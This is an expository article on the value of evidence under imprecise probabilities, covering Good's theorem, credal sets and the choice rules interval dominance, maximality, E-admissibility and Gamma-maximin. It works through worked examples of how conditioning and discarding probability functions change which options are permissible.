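# Valuing evidence by how it narrows the set of permissible options

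## How evidence is valued with one probability, and what changes with a set of them

The value of evidence, which economists and statisticians usually call the value of information, is the improvement an agent can expect from learning something before choosing. A doctor may have good reason to order a scan before choosing a treatment, but not if the treatment would be the same whatever the scan showed. The standard measure of this value assumes that the agent has a single probability for every event that matters to the choice. Many philosophers and statisticians doubt that rational agents always have such probabilities, and they represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead. With a set, a rule for choosing often leaves several options permissible, meaning it does not exclude them, and evidence can then matter because it removes some of them.

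### Options, states and expected utility

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the usual framework in 1954. An option is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and is uncertain about. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the option's utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. The rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

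In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani considers whether to stop for milk on her way home or drive on. Stopping has a utility of 9 whether or not there is already milk in the house. Driving on has a utility of 10 if there is milk and 5 if there is none. If she gives each state a probability of 0.5, stopping has an expected utility of 9 and driving on has 7.5, so she should stop.

Now suppose she can ring home before choosing, and that ringing doesn't lower her utility. If she learns there is milk, she drives on and gets 10; if she learns there is none, she stops and gets 9. Before she rings, each answer has a probability of 0.5, so her expected utility is 9.5. Without the call, her best option has an expected utility of 9, so the call is worth 0.5.

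A phone call of this kind reveals which state is actual. Most evidence only shifts probabilities, and the standard rule for shifting them is conditioning. An agent who learns E sets the new probability of a hypothesis H to its old probability given E, which is p(H and E) divided by p(E). If E had a probability of 0.2, and H and E together had 0.18, the new probability of H is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, whatever the probability of H was before.

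With conditioning in place the ordinary formula for the value of information covers both kinds of case. Write A₁, A₂ and so on for the options, E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results of an observation, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of option A after conditioning on E. Then

value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ).

The first term is what the agent expects from looking at the evidence and then choosing the best option given the result. The second is what the agent expects from choosing the best option now.

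### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that the formula never gives a negative number if the evidence is free. He was answering a problem raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Ayer was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, a horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact and many others. Both probabilities are correct, yet anyone would rather bet using the second, and Ayer asked what could justify that preference. Good answered that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning always does at least as well, in expectation, by taking the evidence into account.

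The proof is short. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, lay it out as a table with a row for each option and a column for each possible result. Each cell holds the expected utility of that option given that result. Averaging along a row, with each column weighted by the probability of its result, gives back the option's expected utility as it stands today. An agent who chooses now has to pick one row and accept its average. An agent who looks first can pick the highest cell in whichever column turns up, and so expects the average of the column maxima. No cell in any row exceeds the highest cell in its own column, so no row average exceeds the average of those maxima. In one line:

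Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) = maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ).

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only when one option is best, or tied for best, after every result with positive probability. Free evidence therefore has positive value if it could change the choice, and no value otherwise.

A diagram shows the same fact. Each option's expected utility, plotted against the probability of some state, is a straight line. The upper edge of these lines is the best the agent can do at each probability, and it bends upwards like a shallow bowl. An observation moves the agent from one point on that edge to one of several others, whose average lies on or above the edge. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey drew this diagram in the 1920s, in a manuscript published only in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.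 Ramsey imagined an agent who adjusts an act continuously as the probability changes. Any shift in probability then changes the best act, so he could conclude that learning something has positive value unless it is irrelevant.

Good did not claim to be the first to prove the theorem. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook, which Good acknowledged, covers the value of sampling. Torsell also names the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as a predecessor. She argued in 1931 that more information never lowers the expected gains of a bettor facing a series of gambles.

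### An urn whose contents the agent knows

Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with two urns. The agent knows that urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0.

Without further information, black has a probability of 0.5 and the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent should take it. If the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked, it takes the bet after X and is certain to win 3, and it declines after Y and gets 0. The expected utility of learning and then choosing is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the information is worth 0.5. The whole gain comes from avoiding the loss of 1 in the half of cases where the urn is Y.

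The agent may learn that the urn is Y, and then the expected utility drops from 1 to 0. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the two policies before the agent learns the result.

In a second version, X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse. The bet is worth 2.2 after X and −0.2 after Y, so the agent still declines after Y. Learning first has an expected utility of 1.1, against 1 for betting without learning, so the information is worth only 0.1. If the split is seven to three, the bet is worth 0.2 even after Y. The agent then bets in either case, and the information is worth nothing, although it still moves the probability of black from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. On this measure, even a large change in belief has no value if it doesn't change the choice.

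### What makes evidence free

Evidence is free when it costs nothing and changes neither the available options nor the utilities of their outcomes. The second condition rules out some apparent counterexamples. Suppose a friend offers to reveal the ending of a novel. Most readers would refuse, though hearing it takes no money and hardly any time. Bradley and Steele reply that this evidence is not free when the case is properly described, because reading the last chapter in suspense and reading it with the ending known are different outcomes, and the friend's remark replaces the better one with the worse. In an example from Skyrms, the observation destroys an option. Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, so he can no longer use it later.

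The proof also assumes that the agent is certain she will condition correctly and then choose the best option. A prisoner who expects a captor to tamper with his brain, so that he will believe the opposite of whatever he observes, has good reason not to look. The assumption can also fail in less extreme cases. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents have good reasons to be uncertain how they will update, and that such agents can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. Good's theorem also depends on the choice of decision theory. Skyrms notes that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's theory, where the value of an act depends partly on what the act would be a sign of.

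The theorem can hold even if the agent does not learn a proposition for certain. Skyrms shows that it is enough, roughly, for the agent's present probabilities to equal the average of the probabilities that the agent expects to have later. But this condition requires the agent to have a single present probability for each event.

### Beliefs as a set of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the question of why the probability that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 would be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. One response is to represent an agent's beliefs by a credal set, the set of probability functions that the agent's evidence does not rule out. (Some philosophers, including Bradley and Steele, call it a representor.) Anything true of every function in the set is true of the agent's beliefs.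 Suppose every function gives snow in London next New Year's Day a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and a higher one than snow at midsummer. Then the agent thinks New Year snow is fairly unlikely but likelier than midsummer snow, and there need be no further fact about how likely the agent thinks it is.

One argument for credal sets is that they can show how much evidence is behind a belief. An agent who knows a coin is fair, and has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, should give heads a probability of 0.5. An agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias might also choose 0.5, having no reason to favour either side. A single number does not distinguish these cases, but a credal set can contain only 0.5 for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single probabilities answer that the agents still differ in how much they would change their probabilities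 after seeing the next toss. That is true, but it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin.

Daniel Ellsberg gave a famous example of such preferences in 1961. An urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite, so nobody who maximises expected utility with one probability function can have both. An agent who is wary of unknown odds can have both with a credal set in which blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3. Some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than textbooks suggest, and even if it were common, that would not make it rational.

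Advocates of credal sets disagree about whether imprecision is ever required. James Joyce holds that beliefs should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so a precise probability is a mistake when the evidence is slight. Others hold only that imprecision is allowed. Both camps distinguish imprecision from not knowing one's own probability. If an agent had a precise probability but could not say what it was, there would still be a correct figure for the value of evidence, though the agent would not know it. The case that matters here is harder, because no such figure exists for the agent.

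The agent's beliefs are the whole set of probability functions, not just the interval of probabilities that the set gives each event. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow, but the two add up to exactly 2/3 under every function in the set. Someone given only the intervals couldn't tell that the sum is fixed, which is why a bet on "blue or yellow" has known odds.

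### Conditioning a set

The standard proposal for updating a credal set on new evidence is member-by-member conditioning, also called generalised conditioning. Under this rule, the agent discards any probability function that gave the evidence probability zero and conditions each of the others on the evidence. The resulting functions form the new set.

An agent considers two states, and its probability functions give state 1 probabilities anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. A test comes out positive with a probability of 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. For the function that starts at 0.25, the probability of state 1 and a positive result is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the probability of state 2 and a positive result is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. After a positive result, this function therefore gives state 1 a probability of 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57. The same calculation for the function that starts at 0.75 gives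 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. A positive result moves the agent's range for state 1 from 0.25–0.75 to about 0.57–0.92, and a negative result would move it to about 0.08–0.43.

Both ranges are narrower than the one before the test, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. How much an agent can learn depends on how much the set excluded to begin with. If the set had contained every probability strictly between 0 and 1, it would still have contained them all after the test, because for each of these values, some function in the set would have been moved to it. Mahtani describes a coin of completely unknown bias that lands heads 24 times in a row. An agent who starts with so wide a set still has the whole range for heads on the next toss.

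### A value for each member of the set

Suppose that the agent in the two-state case can take a bet that wins 1 in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2, or decline it and get 0. Under a function that gives state 1 probability p, the bet has an expected utility of 2p − 1. Over the credal set this runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and so the bet has no single expected utility to compare with 0. The ordinary formula for the value of the test still works under each function separately:

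| Probability of state 1 | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best expected utility now | Expected utility with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The value of the test ranges from 0.05 to 0.30 across the set and is highest in the middle, where the choice between betting and declining is closest. Averaging these values would require weights on the members of the set, and those weights would amount to the single probability function that the agent does not have.

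Good's theorem applies to each row, so none of the values is negative. This does not mean that the agent should always want the test, because each value rests on the assumption that the agent will later choose the best option according to that row's probability function, and an agent with a credal set does not choose by any single function. The theorem therefore does not carry over directly to credal sets, as Bradley and Steele show.

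So there is no single amount by which the evidence raises this agent's expected utility. The agent can instead ask which options the evidence rules out. Before the test, betting has the higher expected utility under some functions in the set, and declining has it under others. After a positive result, state 1 is more probable than not under every function and betting is better under all of them, while after a negative result declining is better under all of them. The agent can therefore know before the test that either result will leave one option that is better under every function, without putting a figure on what the test is worth.

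## Four rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

After a positive test, every function in the agent's credal set favoured betting. The choice is harder when the functions disagree about which option is best, and several rules exist for such cases. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) compares three of them on a problem with two states and three options. Option f pays 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, option g does the reverse, and option h pays 0.4 in either state. The agent's credal set contains a function for every probability p of state 1 from 0.25 to 0.75.

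| Option | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest | Best of the three when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | p | 0.25 | 0.75 | p is 0.5 or more |
| g | 1 − p | 0.25 | 0.75 | p is 0.5 or less |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | never |

Option h is never best because p and 1 − p cannot both be below 0.5. It is also the only option whose expected utility does not depend on p. Only some of the rules allow the agent to choose it.

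### The definitions

EU(a, P) is the expected utility of option a under the probability function P. The lowest value of EU(a, P) over the credal set is low(a), and the highest is high(a). If the credal set has only one member, all four rules below reduce to maximising expected utility.

Interval dominance excludes an option whose highest expected utility lies below the lowest expected utility of some rival. An option a is permissible when

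high(a) ≥ low(b) for every option b.

Writers usually credit this rule to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. In the example, h has the greatest lowest value, 0.4. Options f and g can both reach 0.75, and h itself reaches 0.4, so the rule excludes nothing.

Maximality compares options two at a time and always under the same probability function. It excludes an option if a single rival has higher expected utility under every function in the credal set. An option a is therefore maximal when

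for every option b, there is a P in the credal set with EU(a, P) ≥ EU(b, P).

The economist Amartya Sen stressed the difference between a maximal option and a best one. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) defines both for preferences in general. A greatest, or best, element is at least as desirable as every alternative, while an element is maximal if no alternative is strictly more desirable. The statistician Peter Walley, the main advocate of maximality as a rule for credal sets, set it out in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

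All three options in the example are maximal, including h. Option f would exclude h only if it were better under every function in the set, but it is better only when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.3, f is worth 0.3 and h is worth 0.4. Option g is better than h only when p is below 0.6, and at p = 0.7 it is worth 0.3. So neither f nor g is better than h across the whole set, although at every value of p at least one of them is. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, suggest treating the credal set as a committee of experts. One expert prefers h to f and a different expert prefers h to g, which is enough to make h maximal, but no expert ranks h first.

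E-admissibility requires one expert who does. An option a is E-admissible when

there is a P in the credal set with EU(a, P) ≥ EU(b, P) for every option b.

E-admissibility differs from maximality only in the order of "for every option" and "there is a P". Maximality lets the agent use a different probability function against each rival, while E-admissibility requires an option to be best under a single function. Option f passes because it is best at p = 0.6, g passes because it is best at p = 0.4, and h fails because it is not best at any p in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the rule in 1974, and the E stands for expectation. In Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, an agent who has not settled on one probability function suspends judgment between several, and has no reason based on expected utility to reject an option that is best under one of them. Troffaes, in *Decision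 Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (2007), also finds the rule in a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, and Schervish and colleagues see a precursor in Savage's work on group decisions.

Gamma-maximin gives each option a single score, its lowest expected utility, and picks the option with the highest score:

choose an a for which low(a) is greatest.

Gamma-maximin is named after the Greek letter that many authors use for the credal set. In the example, h scores 0.4 and the other two options score 0.25, so the rule picks h, the one option that E-admissibility excludes. *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982), by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, defends a version in which the agent first discards the probability functions it considers too unreliable and then applies the rule to the rest. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that any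 agent whose preferences satisfy a list of conditions chooses as if it applied the rule to some set of probability functions.

### How the permissible sets fit together

Every E-admissible option is maximal, because if an option is best under some function P, no rival beats it under P, so no rival beats it under every function.

Every maximal option is also permissible under interval dominance. If interval dominance excludes a, then high(a) is below low(b) for some rival b. Under every probability function in the set, a's expected utility is at most high(a) and b's is at least low(b), so b has the higher expected utility and a is not maximal.

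A Gamma-maximin choice is also maximal if the credal set includes its boundary. If some option b beat it under every function, b would beat it under the function where b does worst, so b would have the higher score. Without the boundary, this can fail. Schervish and colleagues change the example so that p is strictly above 0.4 and goes up to 0.75. Option f is then better than h under every function, but the expected utility of f can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so Gamma-maximin scores the two options equally.

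The reverse containments do not hold in general. In a second example from Troffaes, an agent must choose among six bets on a coin, knowing only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and each of the four rules permits a different set of bets.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
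| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance, maximality, Gamma-maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Like h, bet 5 is safe, has the highest lowest value, and is best under no function. Bet 4 is worth less than 2.35 even under the most favourable function, so every rule excludes it. Bet 6 is almost the same as bet 1, but has slightly more to win and something to lose. Bet 1 is better than bet 6 under every function, by between 0.02 and about 0.19, so bet 6 is not maximal. Interval dominance still keeps bet 6 because its highest value, 2.78, is above the lowest value of every other bet.

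Maximality and E-admissibility always agree if there are only two options, because they differ only in whether the agent may use a different function for each rival. Walley proved that they also agree if the agent can choose any random mixture of its options and the credal set is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and includes its boundary. In the three-option example, suppose the agent may toss a fair coin and take f on heads and g on tails. Whichever state is actual, the toss gives a 50% chance of utility 1, so its expected utility is 0.5 under every function. This is always higher than the expected utility of h, so h is no longer maximal.

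The boundary of the credal set matters for this result too. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states in which one option ties for best under a single probability function, on the edge of the credal set, and is not best under any other. Removing that function makes the option no longer E-admissible. The option remains maximal, even if the agent may mix the other options in any proportions, because removing the function does not change how the options compare in pairs.

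### Computing the permissible options

With three options and two states, a table is enough to find the permissible options, but larger problems need a computer. People usually describe a credal set by linear bounds, such as "the probability of state 1 is at least twice that of state 2". Finding low(a) is then a linear program, in which the computer minimises the sum of the state probabilities weighted by a's utilities, subject to those bounds. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, and the rules differ mainly in how many they require.

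Gamma-maximin needs the lowest value of each option, which takes n linear programs for n options. Interval dominance also needs the highest value, so it takes 2n. For maximality, the computer finds the lowest value of EU(b, P) − EU(a, P) for every ordered pair of options, which takes n² − n programs, and rules out a whenever that value is above zero. With 20 options, interval dominance takes 40 programs and maximality takes 380. Troffaes therefore suggests running interval dominance first, since it never discards a maximal option and can leave fewer options for the pairwise comparisons.

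To test whether a is E-admissible, the computer looks for one probability function that is within the bounds of the credal set and makes a at least as good as each rival. For h, it would look for a p with 0.4 ≥ p and 0.4 ≥ 1 − p. The second condition requires p to be at least 0.6, so no p meets both conditions and h fails. Each option needs only one such program, but the program has an extra constraint for every rival. Lev Utkin and Thomas Augustin published this method in 2005, and Daniel Kikuti, Fabio Cozman and Cassio de Campos arrived at it independently the same year.

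Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, consider an agent whose probability bounds are not specified. We know only that the agent definitely rejects certain options from certain lists. If it rejects w from a list that also contains u and v, and keeps those two, then under each probability function compatible with the rejection, either u or v is better than w. The method solves a separate linear problem for each of these possibilities. The resulting credal set need not be convex, because it can consist of a region where u is better than w and a separate region where v is.

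### Objections and replies

The Dutch book argument doesn't help to choose among the rules. A Dutch book is a collection of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues show that an agent who follows maximality, E-admissibility or Gamma-maximin will never strictly prefer every bet in such a collection to not betting. Because the bets together lose in every state, their total has negative expected utility under any probability function P in the agent's set, so at least one of them has negative expected utility under P. None of the rules requires the agent to take that bet. The same argument covers interval dominance, which requires a bet over no bet only when the bet has positive expected utility under every function in the set.

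The main complaint against interval dominance is that it excludes too little. An agent who follows it may take bet 6 while agreeing that bet 1 has higher expected utility on every probability function it considers possible. This is because the rule compares bet 6 on the function most favourable to it with bet 1 on the function least favourable to it, though the two functions can't both be right. Interval dominance is therefore hard to defend as a final rule for choosing. But it is a safe first filter, and it needs only the range of each option's expected utility, which may be all that an adviser has.

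The standard objection to maximality uses the coin toss. If tossing a coin between f and g is better than h under every function, it seems odd to permit h. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that, for a convex credal set that includes its boundary, any option that is not E-admissible is worse under every function than some mixture of E-admissible options. In Troffaes's example, taking bet 2 with probability 0.2 and bet 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected 2.4 on either heads or tails, more than the 2.35 of bet 5.

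A defender of maximality can reply that a mixture counts against h only if the agent can choose it. If the agent can, the mixture belongs on the list of options, and maximality also excludes h. If no randomising device is available, or the choice must not depend on chance, the agent would have to name an option better than h to reject it, and cannot. An advocate of E-admissibility will not accept this, since h is not the best choice under any probability in the credal set. The dispute is about whether that counts against h when no single option is better than h under all of them. Maximality seems right if the agent must identify a better option to reject h, and E-admissibility if it is enough to know that a better one exists.

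E-admissibility faces the opposite complaint, that it forbids caution. Option h guarantees 0.4, while the expected utility of f might be as low as 0.25, so an agent who dislikes not knowing the odds has an understandable reason to take h. Whether an option is E-admissible also depends on which other options are available. Option h is E-admissible when f is the only alternative, because h is better when p is below 0.4, and it is also E-admissible when g is the only alternative. But h is not E-admissible when both f and g are available. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015) compares rules by formal properties of this kind.

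The reply to the second point is that E-admissibility depends on whether any available option is better, so adding an option can change the result. When g is added to f and h, the probability functions that ranked h above f rank g above both. The first point is harder to answer, because Levi considers caution only in choosing among options that are already E-admissible, and h is not one of them.

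Gamma-maximin permits caution but can violate independence, the principle that an agent who prefers one option to another should keep that preference when each is mixed with the same third option by a fair coin toss. Under Gamma-maximin, the agent prefers h to f because h's lowest expected utility is 0.4 and f's is 0.25. When each is mixed with g, the preference reverses, because the lowest expected utility is 0.325 for the mixture of h and g and 0.5 for the mixture of f and g. E-admissibility fares better here, since a mixture of two options that are not E-admissible is never E-admissible.

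Defenders of Gamma-maximin regard the reversal as reasonable. Options f and g hedge each other, because one does well when the other does badly, but h does not hedge g. Blue and yellow also hedge each other in Ellsberg's urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option pays the same in every state and so cannot hedge the others.

Another objection to Gamma-maximin is that it uses very little of the credal set. It evaluates f at p = 0.25 and g at p = 0.75, and the scores would be the same if those were the only two functions in the set. Troffaes compares the rule to playing a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the agent. The rule is sensible when such an opponent exists or when the agent cares only about the worst case. Otherwise, it is less clear why the agent should ignore the functions in between. Seidenfeld has also argued against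 the rule for sequences of choices.

If the agent drops some probability functions from the set, no new option becomes permissible under interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility. A new option can become permissible under Gamma-maximin. For example, when p is restricted to values between 0.5 and 0.75, the permissible option changes from h to f. Learning from evidence differs from dropping functions because conditioning can produce functions that were not in the original set.

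### Permissible and equally good

When a rule permits both f and g, it doesn't follow that the agent finds them equally good, as a small improvement to f shows. If two options are exactly equal in value, improving one even slightly makes it the better choice. But suppose that f pays 1.01 in state 1 instead of 1. Its expected utility becomes 1.01p, and g still does better whenever p is below about 0.498. The agent's credal set contains many functions with lower values of p, so g remains E-admissible and maximal, and it also survives interval dominance. None of these three rules excludes g until f's payoff in state 1 rises above 3, because at p = 0.25 a payoff of 3 gives f an expected utility of 0.75, the same as g's.

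Gamma-maximin is different because it scores each option with a number. If h is not available, f and g tie at 0.25, and the agent treats them as equals, since raising f's payoff to 1.01 lifts its score to 0.2525 and breaks the tie.

Decadt and colleagues interpret a list of permissible options in a way that fits the small-improvement example. If several options remain, the agent has rejected the others, and its information does not warrant a choice among those left. Denœux instead shows how to turn a set of chosen options into a preference relation in which all its members are equally desirable and each is strictly better than every option outside it. Under E-admissibility and maximality, adding an option can change how this relation ranks two existing ones. If f and g are the only options, both are permissible and so count as equally desirable. If the improved option f⁺ is added, f is no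 longer permissible but g still is, so g counts as strictly better than f, although neither has changed.

The agent ranks f⁺ above f but ranks neither of them against g. This lack of ranking can't be equality, because if f⁺ and f were each equal to g, they would be equal to each other.

### Choosing among permissible options

An agent with several permissible options still has to choose one. Levi adds a second test, which applies only to the options that pass the first. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the E-admissible option whose worst payoff across all states is highest. Levi calls this a consideration of security.

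In the three-option example, f and g both have a worst payoff of 0, so they tie on security. If g paid 0.1 in state 1, both would still be E-admissible and the security test would select g. Option h has a worst payoff of 0.4, but it is not E-admissible, so the security test is not applied to it. Gamma-maximin would still select h, because the improved g has a lowest expected utility of only 0.325. The security test in this form also ignores probabilities, so a small difference in payoff in a very unlikely state can decide the choice.

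If the second test ends in a tie, the agent may pick either option. Picking is reasonable when neither the agent's beliefs nor its values favour one option, but it can go wrong when the agent picks repeatedly. An agent that holds f⁺ may swap it for g, since both are permissible, and later swap g for f. Each swap looks harmless, but together they replace f⁺ with f, which is worse under every function in the set. The agent can avoid this by remembering that it gave up f⁺ and refusing the second swap.

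How the agent picks can also matter. Before a fair coin lands, tossing it to choose between f and g has an expected utility of 0.5 under every probability function in the set, while the expected utility of taking f outright ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. A cautious agent therefore has a reason to toss the coin, but once the coin lands, the agent holds f or g and is as uncertain as if it had chosen that option directly.

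Jansen and colleagues propose to compare E-admissible options by how much of the credal set supports them. Their first measure, the maximal extent, is the greatest distance between two probability functions under which the option is best. In the committee picture, this is how far apart two experts can be while both recommend the same option. The region where an option is best can be long and thin, with a large maximal extent, yet cover little of the credal set. They therefore add the uniform extent, which reflects the size of the largest regular shape that fits inside the region. Both measures can be computed by linear programming.

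Jansen and colleagues illustrate the measures with four options (f, g, h and one other) and a credal set in which p runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Only f and g are E-admissible. Option f is best from 0.5 to 0.8 and g from 0.3 to 0.5, so their maximal extents are 0.3 and 0.2, and their uniform extents are 0.15 and 0.1. Jansen and colleagues conclude that one could argue for f. However, that argument assumes that a wider range of probabilities is stronger support, which comes close to spreading equal weight over the members of the credal set, and doing that would give the agent a single probability function after all.

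Jansen and colleagues also define a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. As with maximality, an option can be compared with each rival under a different probability function, but no two of these functions may be further apart than a limit ε that the agent sets. A limit of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough limit gives maximality. The distance between two functions is the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each state. In the original three-option example, h does at least as well as f when p is at most 0.4, and at least as well as g when p is at least 0.6. The closest such functions differ by 0.2 on each of the two states, so h becomes permissible once ε reaches 0.4.

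The fourth option in the illustration pays 0.6 in state 1 and 11/35 (about 0.31) in state 2. It ties with h under Gamma-maximin, since both have a lowest expected utility of 0.4, and neither is E-admissible. But the fourth option passes the intermediate rule at ε = 0.2, while h still fails at ε = 0.3. An agent who uses Gamma-maximin could break the tie in favour of the fourth option because the experts who support it are closer to agreeing with one another.

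## When evidence reduces the number of permissible options

An agent can learn about a coin's bias by tossing it, or by hearing from the manufacturer that the coin favours tails. *Learning Probabilities* (Baltag, Rafiee Rad and Smets, 2019) treats these as two kinds of learning. The manufacturer's report eliminates every probability function on which heads is more likely than tails. Tosses don't eliminate any bias strictly between 0 and 1, because every such bias makes any finite run of heads and tails possible.

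Under three of the four rules, an agent that only discards functions from its credal set never gains a permissible option. An agent that instead conditions on the result of an observation can gain one, lose one or swap one for another.

### Discarding members of the credal set

Evidence can eliminate probability functions without being specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of evidence that a coin's bias towards heads is between 2/3 and 1. Suppose that state 1 in the three-option example is heads on the next toss. The agent started with every probability from 0.25 to 0.75, and this evidence leaves only those from 0.667 to 0.75. Option f is best under all of them, so g is no longer E-admissible.

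Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, if an agent discards functions from a credal set C and keeps a subset D, every option permissible under D was already permissible under C.

If an option *a* is E-admissible under D, some function in D makes it best. That function is also in C, so *a* was already E-admissible under C.

If a is maximal under D, then for each rival there is a function in D under which a does at least as well. These functions are also in C, so a was already maximal under C.

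For interval dominance, moving from C to D cannot raise an option's highest expected utility or lower its lowest. So if high(a) is at least low(b) over D, the same is true over C, where high(a) is no smaller and low(b) is no larger.

Troffaes's six bets on a coin illustrate the property. The agent first knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and then learns that it is at least 0.5.

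| Rule | Permissible bets before | Permissible bets after |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 3 |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Gamma-maximin | 5 | 3 |

After the news, bet 3 is worth at least 2.5. Bet 2 is worth at most 2 and bet 5 is worth 2.35, so the first three rules exclude both. Gamma-maximin now picks bet 3, which it did not permit before.

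Gamma-maximin lacks the property because discarding functions can raise one option's lowest expected utility without changing another's. In the three-option example, cutting the range to 0.5–0.75 raises the lowest expected utility of f to 0.5, above the 0.4 of h, so the choice moves from h to f. Troffaes adds that this rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule would still pick h alone. The number of options that Gamma-maximin permits is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent knows.

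Discarding functions does not always remove an option. If the agent cuts the range from 0.25–0.75 to 0.45–0.55, its beliefs become much more precise, but f and g are both still E-admissible because each is better than the other on one side of 0.5. Maximality now excludes h because f is better than h under every remaining function. Under Gamma-maximin, the number of permissible options rises from one to two because f and g both have a minimum expected value of 0.45.

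### Why conditioning is different

Conditioning a set of probability functions member by member mostly replaces the functions instead of discarding them. If every function in the old set gave the evidence a probability below 1, the old and new sets share no members, because every function in the new set gives it a probability of 1. The three proofs therefore do not apply.

The payoffs of f, g and h depend only on the state, so the agent needs only the probability of state 1 to evaluate them. Even the range of this probability moves beyond its old limits, because a result that favours state 1 raises its probability under every function that did not already set it at 0 or 1, including the function that started highest. An informative result in a two-state problem always produces some probabilities that the agent had ruled out, unless the old range reached 0 or 1.

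An option that was never best can become best once the agent learns the result. The agent then compares the options only on the possibilities that fit the result, and an option that does badly overall may do well on those.

### A test of known accuracy

Suppose the agent in the three-option example can observe a test before choosing. The test has accuracy r, meaning it points to the actual state with probability r, whichever state that is. The odds of state 1 are p/(1 − p). A result pointing to state 1 multiplies these odds by r/(1 − r) under every function in the set, and a result pointing to state 2 divides them by the same number.

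At 80% accuracy the multiplier is 4. The agent used this test earlier for its bet on state 1, and a result for state 1 again moves the range to 0.571–0.923. Over that range, f is worth at least 0.571, g is worth at most 0.429, and h is worth 0.4, so f is the only permissible option under all four rules. After a result for state 2, the range is 0.077–0.429 and only g is permissible.

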